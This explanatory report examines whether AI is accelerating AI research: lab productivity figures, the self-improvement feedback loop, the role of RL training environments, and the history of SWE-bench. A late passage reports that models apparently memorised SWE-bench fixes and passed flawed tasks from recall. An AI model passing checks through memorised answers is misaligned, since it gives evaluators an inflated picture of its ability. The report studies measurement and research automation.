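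Each agent also had an AI reviewer. Over about fifteen rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But they listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar weakness in DAYJOB's fund-report task, where it caught two small pricing errors but missed a huge one. Both results may come from the same failure to tell which problems matter. If so, office tasks that penalise this failure could also help with research, though neither study tested this.

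Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive quick progress through RL. They had only two papers, both bad, so they couldn't tell whether the reviewing assistants recognised bad work or rejected everything. A model can't learn from a reviewer that rejects every attempt, and a more lenient reviewer would provide a training signal, but possibly the wrong one. One outside reviewing tool recommended acceptance for early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

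Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The task required the agent to write a paper even if it found nothing worth publishing. Still, the reviewers identified specific faults, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness reproduced nearly all of them. That agent also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days.

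More capable models have come out since, so these results may understate what the best agents can do. The researchers also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. But the setup is unlikely to explain the contrast with engineering, because in an earlier experiment by much the same group, an older Claude model in the same harness built and released a phone app by itself.

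### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic, which sells Claude, has published several of its own measures of how much Claude contributes to the company's research and engineering.

| Measure | Result | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merged code written by Claude, May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic's records |
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8 times | Lines of code |
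| Output with Mythos Preview against no AI, March 2026 | 4 times | Median estimate of 130 research staff |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26% | Ratings of internal work records |
| Overall pace of AI research, August 2026 | Significantly faster, but not twice as fast | Anthropic's Risk Report |

The gains get smaller as the measures get closer to research progress. Anthropic says that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain, and that the staff's estimates were probably somewhat high too. The last row, from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), is the most informative because it concerns the pace of research itself, and Anthropic had little commercial reason to report a low figure. It is also among the most recent, so better models since March can't explain why it is below the staff's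 estimate.

The Anthropic R&D Automation Index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, or "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work and worked fully autonomously in none of the areas measured.

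Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so part of the rise from under 1% to 26% could reflect how they interpret the records, though the rise is probably too large for that to explain all of it. The index also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If the 26% had taken up 26% of staff time and now took none, the same staff would finish all the work in 74% of the time, or 1.35 times as fast. The real gain from that share of the work would be smaller, since a person still supervises it.

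Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgment. It picked 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher was about to take a detour, then showed Claude the work so far and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whose idea was better. The judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher about 20% of the time.

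Taken alone, the 64% sounds as if Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. If the 20% holds for Mythos Preview too, it would match them only if about two thirds of their decisions were of the kind that led to a detour:

$$0.64x + 0.20(1-x) = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 0.68$$

They seem unlikely to go wrong that often. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests improvement, although the judge came from the same family of models.

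In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. A person had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Flat results don't contradict the claim about an intern, since a company can give a system more work even if the system's success rate on a fixed set of tasks doesn't improve. But they count against the idea that research ability is rising as fast as speed on training code.

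### Is fast, cheap engineering enough?

Anthropic argues that Claude could let each researcher direct far more experiments than before, even if it never learns to choose which questions to study. In its account, breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and most progress in between is incremental. Researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic says Claude is already good at that kind of work.

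The papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote are evidence for the opposite view, since the agents ran hundreds of experiments cheaply and learned little from them. But nobody was directing the research. A good supervisor who checked in for an hour a day might have told the agent on the second morning to try a real dataset. The experiment tested whether agents can replace researchers, whereas Anthropic's argument requires only that they make researchers much more productive. The two sides differ on how much expert attention agents need to stay on a useful track. The agents' poor judgment matters little if one researcher can steer fifty projects, but it limits how much research gets done if each project needs half a day of a researcher's attention every day.

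Anthropic concedes that speeding up one step moves the bottleneck elsewhere, and says that human review of code has already become one. Computing power is another bottleneck, because coding an experiment faster doesn't reduce the number of chips needed to run it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs used the rest.

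One can estimate the effect from what laboratories spend. If a laboratory divides its budget sensibly between staff and computing, a 1% increase in either should raise research output in proportion to its share of the budget. Researchers' pay was around a third of the cost of training models, according to another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If that share stayed fixed and AI made every researcher four times as productive, with no more computing, total research effort would rise by a factor of

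$$4^{1/3} \approx 1.6$$

Researchers would have to be eight times as productive to double the pace of progress. A factor of 1.6 fits Anthropic's two statements surprisingly well, since its staff estimated four times the output while the company saw less than twice the pace. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the spending estimate dates from 2024 and both of Anthropic's figures are rough. If experiments and researchers can't easily replace each other, the gain would be even smaller.

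Uneven progress within training has a similar effect. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them by a factor of 52. Training then needs about 51% of the original computing (0.5 + 0.5/52), and further work on the first process saves almost nothing until someone improves the second. Some processes are also close to their limits. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts. AI would speed up the parts that are easy to check, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and progress would slow again when harder parts, such as new model designs, limited overall progress.

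### Does the feedback sustain itself?

The economists and AI researchers who wrote with Cunningham ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if staff and computing stopped growing. They follow one improvement around a loop. A better model raises research effort, more effort produces more efficient algorithms, and more efficient algorithms produce a still better model. The acceleration sustains itself if

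$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term, *r*, is the return to research. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs also grew about threefold, so *r* is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. The last term, ε<sub>C,A</sub>, describes how capabilities respond to efficiency. Capabilities are measured by Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index, so ε<sub>C,A</sub> is 6.5.

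The middle term is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the index, and nobody has measured it well. For the product to exceed 1, this term has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. If research had become four times as productive since then, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point would have added (ln 4)/16, or about 9%, to research productivity. A one-point gain would then lead to a further 0.56 points, which would lead to another 0.32. The series adds up to about 2.3 points, so the feedback more than doubles an outside improvement but then dies out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction with a different model,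 in which rapid progress can happen without self-amplification and self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration.

The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs:

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Gain per point so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency triples each year, research 4 times as productive | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency triples each year, research twice as productive | 15% | 4% |
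| Efficiency grows tenfold each year, research 4 times as productive | 7% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold each year, research twice as productive | 7% | 4% |

Cunningham and colleagues list the tenfold figure, a 2026 estimate for the whole training process, but don't use it in their calculation. If it is right and research inputs only tripled, the loop is just above the threshold on the staff's estimate. However, a doubling of productivity is the better assumption, because the model uses the effect on all research effort, including computing, and Anthropic estimated that effect at less than a doubling. On those numbers, the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining in either case.

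These are averages over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests its researchers found the agents much more useful than before. The newest models could be close to a threshold that the average hasn't reached.

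Even if the loop did take off, the acceleration might stay narrow. Research on algorithms needs only some abilities, and those could improve quickly while skill at messier work did not. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration, and expect it mainly in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. If AI research can speed up without the skills of an accountant, developers don't need office environments to start the loop, and speedruns might be enough.

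### How to isolate transfer

None of the measurements described above isolates transfer from office work to AI research. RE-Bench, Anthropic's tests and the rejected papers all involved finished models trained on many kinds of task. The experiments on simulated retailers and offices used known training tasks, but they tested the models on other tools and office work, not on research.

A suitable experiment would start with several identical copies of one capable model. One would get no further training. Others would get the same amount of RL on office tasks, software repair or research tasks such as speedruns, and one would practise on games, to show how much any practice with tools helps. The researchers would need to remove programming from the office tasks, since an agent that writes scripts to clean up spreadsheets is practising software engineering. They should use the same harness for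 all the copies and repeat each kind of training, because two runs on the same tasks can give different results.

The test should then measure the five parts of research separately. If office practice improved the running of experiments but not the choice of questions, that would suggest it teaches persistence and organisation. An improvement in judging results would be more interesting, since poor judgment was the agents' main weakness in Kirgis and colleagues' study. If only the model trained on research tasks improved, laboratories that want AI researchers would have to build research environments.

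Measuring judgment would be the expensive part. Suppose experts accept 20% of the papers from one model, and training on office work raises this to 30%. It would take about 290 papers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. At $3,000 per paper, that is $870,000 per model, before paying reviewers. Scoring papers on a six-point scale and giving every model the same questions would reduce the number needed. Using a small open model would be much cheaper, but the experiment would show no difference if the model can't finish a research project with or without the extra training.

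A laboratory could learn a good deal about this transfer at lower cost by leaving the office tasks out of one training run and comparing the resulting model with its usual one on research tasks that neither was trained on.

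## How much does the supply of environments determine the pace of AI progress?

The supply of office tasks could set the pace of AI progress even if they teach a model nothing about AI research, because developers may need them to make good use of more computing power. Barber and Denain warn that laboratories without varied, high-quality environments risk wasting much of the computing power they use for RL. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, agrees that environments matter, but he expects better ones to keep progress on its existing trend rather than lift it above that trend. The public record fits his view somewhat better, though no published measurement separates the effect of environments from the effects of everything else that developers improved at the same time.

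### Computing power without enough tasks

Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 3.2 million attempts, and each task stays useful for 320 of them (five runs of 64 attempts). It then needs 10,000 tasks. If it has only 5,000, half the attempts go to tasks that the model already passes every time, and the model learns nothing from those under GRPO. If it has 20,000, it lacks the compute to use half of them. The scarcer input limits progress, and adding more of the other helps very little. Erdil and colleagues mean this when they call data and compute complements, although in practice the limit is less sharp.

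Environments can be a bottleneck one year and not the next. Demand for tasks also doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to computing. If a laboratory uses ten times as much computing on RL while attempts become five times longer, it can make only twice as many attempts, so it needs about twice as many tasks. But these tasks have to be longer, so each takes experts more time to write. A shortage is therefore more likely to affect long, hard tasks than tasks in general.

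The usual argument that environments are a bottleneck compares them with the data for pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. Kourabi and Patel point out that pretraining had the entire internet to draw on, while developers have to build most reinforcement learning (RL) tasks from scratch. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize make the same comparison and ask readers to imagine writing a whole pretraining corpus by hand. Barber and Denain cite the researcher Kevin Lu, who has argued that scaling up environments is a key challenge for continued progress.

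An earlier SemiAnalysis article by Patel and AJ (2025), *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, reports that Alibaba noticeably improved its Qwen model with fewer than 4,000 questions and answers in one stage of RL. But suitable questions take a lot of filtering and many trial runs to find, because each must be new to the model, as hard as possible but still within its reach, and part of a set covering many subjects. Alibaba then ran another stage across more than 20 domains and didn't say how many examples it used.

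The same article describes limits that more tasks wouldn't remove. If an environment responds slowly, the model is idle for much of each attempt. Most environments run on ordinary processors, which the laboratory has to connect to its AI chips. A task that takes hours also delays the next update to the model. Some of what people call a shortage of environments is therefore due to a lack of engineering.

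Most proponents have a commercial interest in the claim. Mechanize and some of Barber and Denain's interviewees sell environments, and SemiAnalysis sells analysis of the industry. Laboratories' spending is better evidence, but hard to interpret. They spend only a few percent as much on environments as on compute. If good tasks were the main limit and money could buy them quickly, laboratories would presumably move more of their budgets from compute to tasks. Either extra tasks aren't worth that much, or suppliers can't produce good ones fast enough. Greenblatt favours the second explanation, because companies have an industrial process for buying more compute and nothing comparable for environments.

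How severe the bottleneck is also depends on how much training in one environment helps with other tasks. If practice across many environments teaches general problem-solving, each new skill should require fewer new environments. Laboratories are betting that it does, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, quoted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, thinks the need for so much expert-made data shows that today's systems still lack a core ability to learn, which he takes as a reason to expect slower progress.

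### Are better environments already part of the trend?

Greenblatt's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) responds to a prediction he had heard that performance would jump once laboratories obtained good environments. The reasoning was that they had spent heavily on RL computing but had trained on poor environments.

He replies that improvements to environments are already "priced into the existing trend". He thinks labs were buying better environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, and that these environments account for a substantial part of the progress in that period. The trend is the sum of many advances, each of which looks huge to the people working on it. If the next advance hadn't come, progress would have slowed. So we should expect to see promising new sources of improvement while the trend continues steadily.

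Greenblatt doesn't rule out a jump, though better environments would be only one possible cause. He counts perhaps two advances in about twenty years that massively broke the trend: training neural networks at a large scale, beginning with AlexNet in 2012, and scaling up pretraining, beginning with GPT-1 in 2018. That suggests about one per decade, or a 10% chance each year. He gives a range of one every twenty years to one every seven, which implies 5 to 14% a year.

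Greenblatt answers four objections in the post. One is that companies neglected environments until recently, so the gains are still to come. He replies that companies have to take the extra effort from other work that was nearly as useful. If a team leaves a project that would have added three points to a benchmark score and builds environments that add four, the company gains only one point. He grants that environments could be a far better use of resources than anything else, but sees little public evidence that they are.

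Another objection is that AI will soon build good environments by itself, which would speed up training and produce better AI. Greenblatt expects this to happen gradually, because models can help people build mediocre environments long before they can build excellent ones alone. He roughly guesses that engineers take a few days to build a new class of high-quality environments, so a model might need to complete 24-hour tasks 80% of the time to build one mostly alone. He thought that was about three years away. AI-made environments have since become common, but few outsiders can judge whether they meet his standard.

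A third objection is that companies keep botching their largest training runs and will progress quickly once they get them right. Greenblatt estimates that even a fourfold gain in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, is worth only about half a year of progress. The last objection concerns an OpenAI advance in checking answers, which helped a model reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He guesses that the advance is worth less than three months of progress in software engineering. Google DeepMind did about as well at the Olympiad, probably without the same advance.

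Readers raised several objections to Greenblatt's post. Vladimir Nesov argued that companies take a long time to turn an idea into a good product. After OpenAI's first chatbots, Anthropic took about a year and a half to catch up, and Google took more than two years. By analogy, laboratories would learn to do RL well only in 2026 or 2027, so much of the benefit could still have been to come when Greenblatt wrote. Another reader distrusted the comparison with market prices, because AI companies are short of people and of ways to test ideas, and may leave obvious improvements undone. A reader on Redwood Research's site asked why Greenblatt, who expected substantial gains from automated environment-building, didn't give them more weight.

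Commenters also disputed Greenblatt's estimate that training on one hard software task takes $10 to $1,000 of computing. One pointed him to Mechanize's figure of $2,400. Greenblatt answered that Mechanize probably overstated spending on the average environment by a factor of ten or more. He added that laboratories train on many small tasks, and that the prices they charge customers can easily be three times what they pay for computing. Another commenter thought Greenblatt's estimate was far too low because 100 training steps of about 100 attempts each make 10,000 attempts. That is the total for a run, and would be the number per task only if the whole run used a single task.

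Greenblatt's argument applies to almost any promising advance and would usually be right, but it contains little evidence about environments in particular. It also supports part of the bottleneck claim. Developers may need to keep improving environments just to keep progress on trend, in which case it would slow if they stopped. Both sides agree that a shortage would slow progress, but they disagree about whether a better supply would speed it up much.

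### What the trends show

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how far its capability *C* exceeds the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The number *α* determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap, they could compare an old model with a new one even if no single benchmark suited both.

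According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. The earlier rate was therefore about 8 points a year. METR's time horizon has also grown faster. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's update of January 2026, gives these doubling times:

| Period | Time to double | Growth per year |
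| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the recent doubling time may be a little longer. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In May it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Any acceleration or slowdown since then is very hard to detect with this measure.

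Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the speed-up was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later results. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, METR's time horizon, and a combination of mathematics tests. The best fit used one straight line for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and another for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

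The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't focused on that setting, which would fit the view that models improve fastest at the kinds of tasks they're trained on. But only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

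These measures are also a poor guide to the effect of training environments for office work. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A single index hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images. If a laboratory bought a thousand accounting environments and its model improved only at accounting, the index would hardly change.

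### How has Greenblatt's prediction fared?

The answer depends on which trend one uses. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch index in August 2025, just before Greenblatt's post, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The gain is about 16 points a year, almost exactly the rate since 2024. Spending on environments and other training data grew quickly over those months, but the index showed no obvious jump, much as Greenblatt had predicted.

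Time horizons grew faster than he expected. He extrapolated in the post that in three years models would complete half of the easily checked tasks that take a professional a month. To get there from GPT-5's horizon of about three and a half hours, the horizon would have to double roughly every six and a half months. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of about three and a half months. That is much faster than the long-run trend but no faster than the trend since 2024.

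In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. Several models had exceeded his expectations, and he had seen agents complete software projects that would take people months or years. With his own harness, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two large software projects, though the code quality was low.

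He doesn't list a sudden improvement in environments among his main reasons. He emphasises that some software is cheap and easy to check, so developers can train on it more easily, and an agent can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until they pass. He had expected horizons on such tasks that need few new ideas to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, and now thinks they are about 20 times as long. He also expects more pretraining and better harnesses to help in 2026. His mistake about the speed of progress in this area therefore isn't good evidence that environments caused a jump.

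### Why the timing doesn't show the cause

Progress accelerated at about the time OpenAI announced o1. Epoch AI notes that in the same months, developers trained more heavily with RL, had models produce reasoning tokens, and let them use more computing for each answer. The timing therefore can't show which change caused the acceleration, let alone whether the computing or the tasks made the RL effective.

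OpenAI's models come closest to a controlled comparison. Kourabi and Patel say that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use the same base model as GPT-4o, meaning the model that pretraining produces before any RL. If so, a new base model can't explain the differences between them. Ho and colleagues estimated their capabilities on a scale where the frontier rises by about 0.55 units a year:

| Model | Released | Capability | Gain |
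| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | +0.51 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | +0.14 |

OpenAI achieved the total gain of 0.88 units in 15 months, compared with about 19 months at the typical rate of frontier progress. Later training and longer thinking can therefore produce very large gains without a new base model. But more than half of the gain came with o1, which OpenAI trained mainly on mathematics and coding, where tasks are relatively cheap to make. From o1 to GPT-5, while the market for environments was growing, capability rose by 0.37 units in eight months, almost exactly the usual rate. This is the result to expect if Greenblatt's argument is right, although the usual rate was calculated partly from these same models.

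Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google spent less than 5% as much computing on the later training of Gemini 2.5 Pro as on its pretraining, and say that the model gained significantly from more pretraining. Yet Ho and colleagues found that ten leading models, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, differed by only about 0.2 units on the index, or roughly four months of progress. A strong base model can apparently make up for less RL, at least on the benchmarks in the index.

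The clearest evidence that environments matter comes from smaller experiments, such as DeepSeek's comparison of training on varied tasks with training on coding and search. On the largest software projects, the harness probably matters more than the environments. Greenblatt found that simple harnesses weren't enough to get the best results, and the supply of environments can't explain why the same model does better in one harness than another. One reader of his follow-up said that such projects are unusually easy to split up and delegate, which would help agents even without special training.

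Environments may have more influence on which skills improve than on the overall pace. Greenblatt suspects that models' judgment in a field improves mainly through pretraining or RL in that field, and he estimates that pretraining progress is two to three times slower than AI progress overall. If he is right, a profession with few good environments would improve at the pace of pretraining, even while the overall index stayed on trend.

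### How much does a model learn from one attempt?

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that RL teaches a model very little for the computing it uses. He compares RL with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token of a text and then learns from the correct one. In the simplest form of RL, the model has to write a whole attempt before it gets a single score.

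One can estimate the difference in bits. If a model gave the correct next token a probability of one half, seeing that token provides one bit of information. A pass-or-fail grade on a task with pass rate *p* provides on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The pass-or-fail result of an attempt provides at most one bit of information, when the model passes half the time, and only 0.14 bits when it passes 2% of the time. Training on 100,000 tokens of text might provide on the order of 100,000 bits, while an RL attempt of the same length provides no more than one. If attempts become five times longer, RL provides one-fifth as much information per token.

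Ord argues that the returns from RL have been modest in practice. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL for o3 as for o1, and Ord estimates that this helped about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens per answer. Patel and AJ, who are much more optimistic about RL, agree that it uses compute inefficiently, even if it needs few examples.

The main weakness of the comparison is that some bits are more useful than others. Much of the information in a web page is about which of several equally good words the writer chose, while a grade on the March ledger shows whether the model did the job. RL also starts from a model that has already learned a lot about accounting, so a small amount of well-chosen information may be enough to get it to use that knowledge reliably. OpenAI's large gains on one base model suggest that this happens.

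Better graders can also provide more information. A rubric with 43 yes-or-no criteria could provide up to 43 bits per attempt, though overlapping criteria and predictable answers would reduce that number. Even 43 bits is tiny compared with 100,000, but it is a large improvement on one. Ord's argument therefore gives laboratories another reason to pay for good environments.

The early growth of RL may also be hard to repeat. Suppose a developer spends 5 units of computing on RL for every 100 on pretraining. It can increase RL twentyfold, to 100 units, while less than doubling its total training budget. After that, RL can grow much faster than the total only by taking computing from pretraining. Redwood Research asked in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) whether progress would slow substantially once RL had caught up with the available computing. The Epoch index hadn't slowed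 by September 2026, but new data centres and more pretraining could be hiding a decline in RL's contribution.

### From paid work to more computing

Environments can also speed up progress indirectly, through revenue. If training makes a model better at spreadsheets, more firms will pay for it, and the developer can spend the money on chips. This works even if the spreadsheet training doesn't improve the model at anything else.

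Revenue has grown enough to matter. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a single source cited by Reuters. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, about three fifths of that revenue, but some of this spending goes to serving customers rather than to research and training.

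Greenblatt's estimate that a fourfold gain in effective compute is worth half a year of progress gives a rough idea of the effect. If a developer's computing grows by a factor *g*, the time gained is

$$\Delta t = 6\ \text{months} \times \frac{\ln g}{\ln 4}$$

Environments can speed up progress indirectly, by raising revenue that pays for more computing power, but this effect is large only when they open up large new markets, as training on code probably did. If new environments raised Anthropic's revenue by 10%, and it spent the usual three fifths of the extra $6.5 billion on computing power, it would have about 10% more computing power, which would bring progress forward by less than two weeks. If environments doubled its revenue and its computing power grew in proportion, the gain would be three months.

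Nobody has published an estimate of how much revenue environments bring in. Revenue also depends on the quality of the base model, the price and how convenient the software is. Investors also pay for computing before the revenue arrives. Greenblatt guessed that OpenAI would spend around $30 billion in 2025, well above its revenue. A model that looks as if it will soon do accountants' work could therefore attract money for chips before many accountants use it.

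Extra money also buys less computing when chip makers can't increase production. In his 2026 follow-up, Greenblatt saw signs of a memory chip shortage and expected growth in computing to start slowing within about three years, because of limits on production or investment. He had earlier guessed that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years after growth in computing did. If progress takes about as long to speed up when computing grows faster, much of the computing bought with revenue from this year's office work would affect models only near the end of the decade.

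## Does publishing a benchmark speed up the capability it measures?

Publishing a benchmark costs far less than training a model, but it could speed up AI progress in three ways. A benchmark gives developers a target and lets them see where a competitor's model does better and whether a change to their own has helped. Its format can become a template for training tasks, because benchmark tasks and training tasks have the same parts. Rising scores can also attract funding if they convince investors that the technology works.

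If the invoice task were published as a benchmark, an AI company might try to improve its model's handling of duplicate invoices because a rival had scored higher. A start-up might copy the format for a thousand other fictional firms, and an investor might fund the start-up after seeing the scores. The software benchmark SWE-bench has the best-documented history of this kind.

### SWE-bench as a target

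Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from repairs that programmers had already made. They started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that fixed a reported problem and changed the project's tests. After the same kind of before-and-after check that SWE-rebench later used, 2,294 tasks remained. The model gets the problem report and the old code and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see.

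Jimenez and colleagues hoped that realistic, difficult benchmarks would help shape how language models develop. They also worried that very low scores might put off people building early systems, so they released an easier set of 300 tasks, SWE-bench Lite, "to encourage adoption". Scores then rose quickly:

| Date | Version | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | Full, 2,294 tasks | 1.96% (Claude 2) |
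| August 2024 | Full | 20% (best agent) |
| August 2024 | Verified, 500 tasks | 33.2% (GPT-4o) |
| About August 2025 | Verified | 74.9% (best model) |
| February 2026 | Verified | 80.9% (best model) |
| Later in 2026 | Verified | 93.9% (best model) |

The last figure comes from a member of the SWE-bench team, who called the Verified version saturated.

The table overstates how much the models themselves improved. Claude 2 had to write its fix in one go from files a search program picked out, while later agents could explore the code and run it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with a better one. Removing bad tasks also raised scores. GPT-4o scored 16% on the full benchmark and 33.2% on Verified.

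OpenAI built Verified to monitor how well models can act on their own, which it tracks under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. It thought the original benchmark underestimated this ability. Software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks and flagged 68.3% for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest. Verified then also became a standard figure in announcements of new models, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many Chinese developers competed for small leads on it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*.

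### What did the scores measure?

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow. For example, one set imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

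OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models and find out whether they had seen the tasks in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had such a parameter. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text were likely to have seen the tasks.

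The faulty 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, so a model that scores 93.9% must pass at least 51 of them. It could do so by guessing unstated requirements from the surrounding code, which takes some skill, or simply by remembering the fixes. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of tasks had errors, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

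The Decoder notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to retire the benchmark, since contamination can make competitors' models look better than they are. But OpenAI's own model had also been exposed to the answers, and anyone can check the published examples.

OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but the best score on its 731 public tasks also rose quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the faults made tasks easier because the tests accepted incomplete fixes.

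Real programming skill improved, but by less than the scores suggest. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their also rejecting about a third of the original human fixes. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't consider the rejection rate evidence of a fundamental limit on their ability.

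The share of fixes that maintainers would accept also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. METR calls this weak evidence, and the difference is no longer statistically significant among only the models that led the field when they were released.

### A template for training tasks

Jimenez and colleagues released the benchmark with a training set of 19,000 similar tasks from 37 other projects. The training set had no working copies of the software to run tests in, so a model could learn from it only by imitating human fixes. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) introduced the first public training environment to combine real GitHub tasks with installed software and tests.

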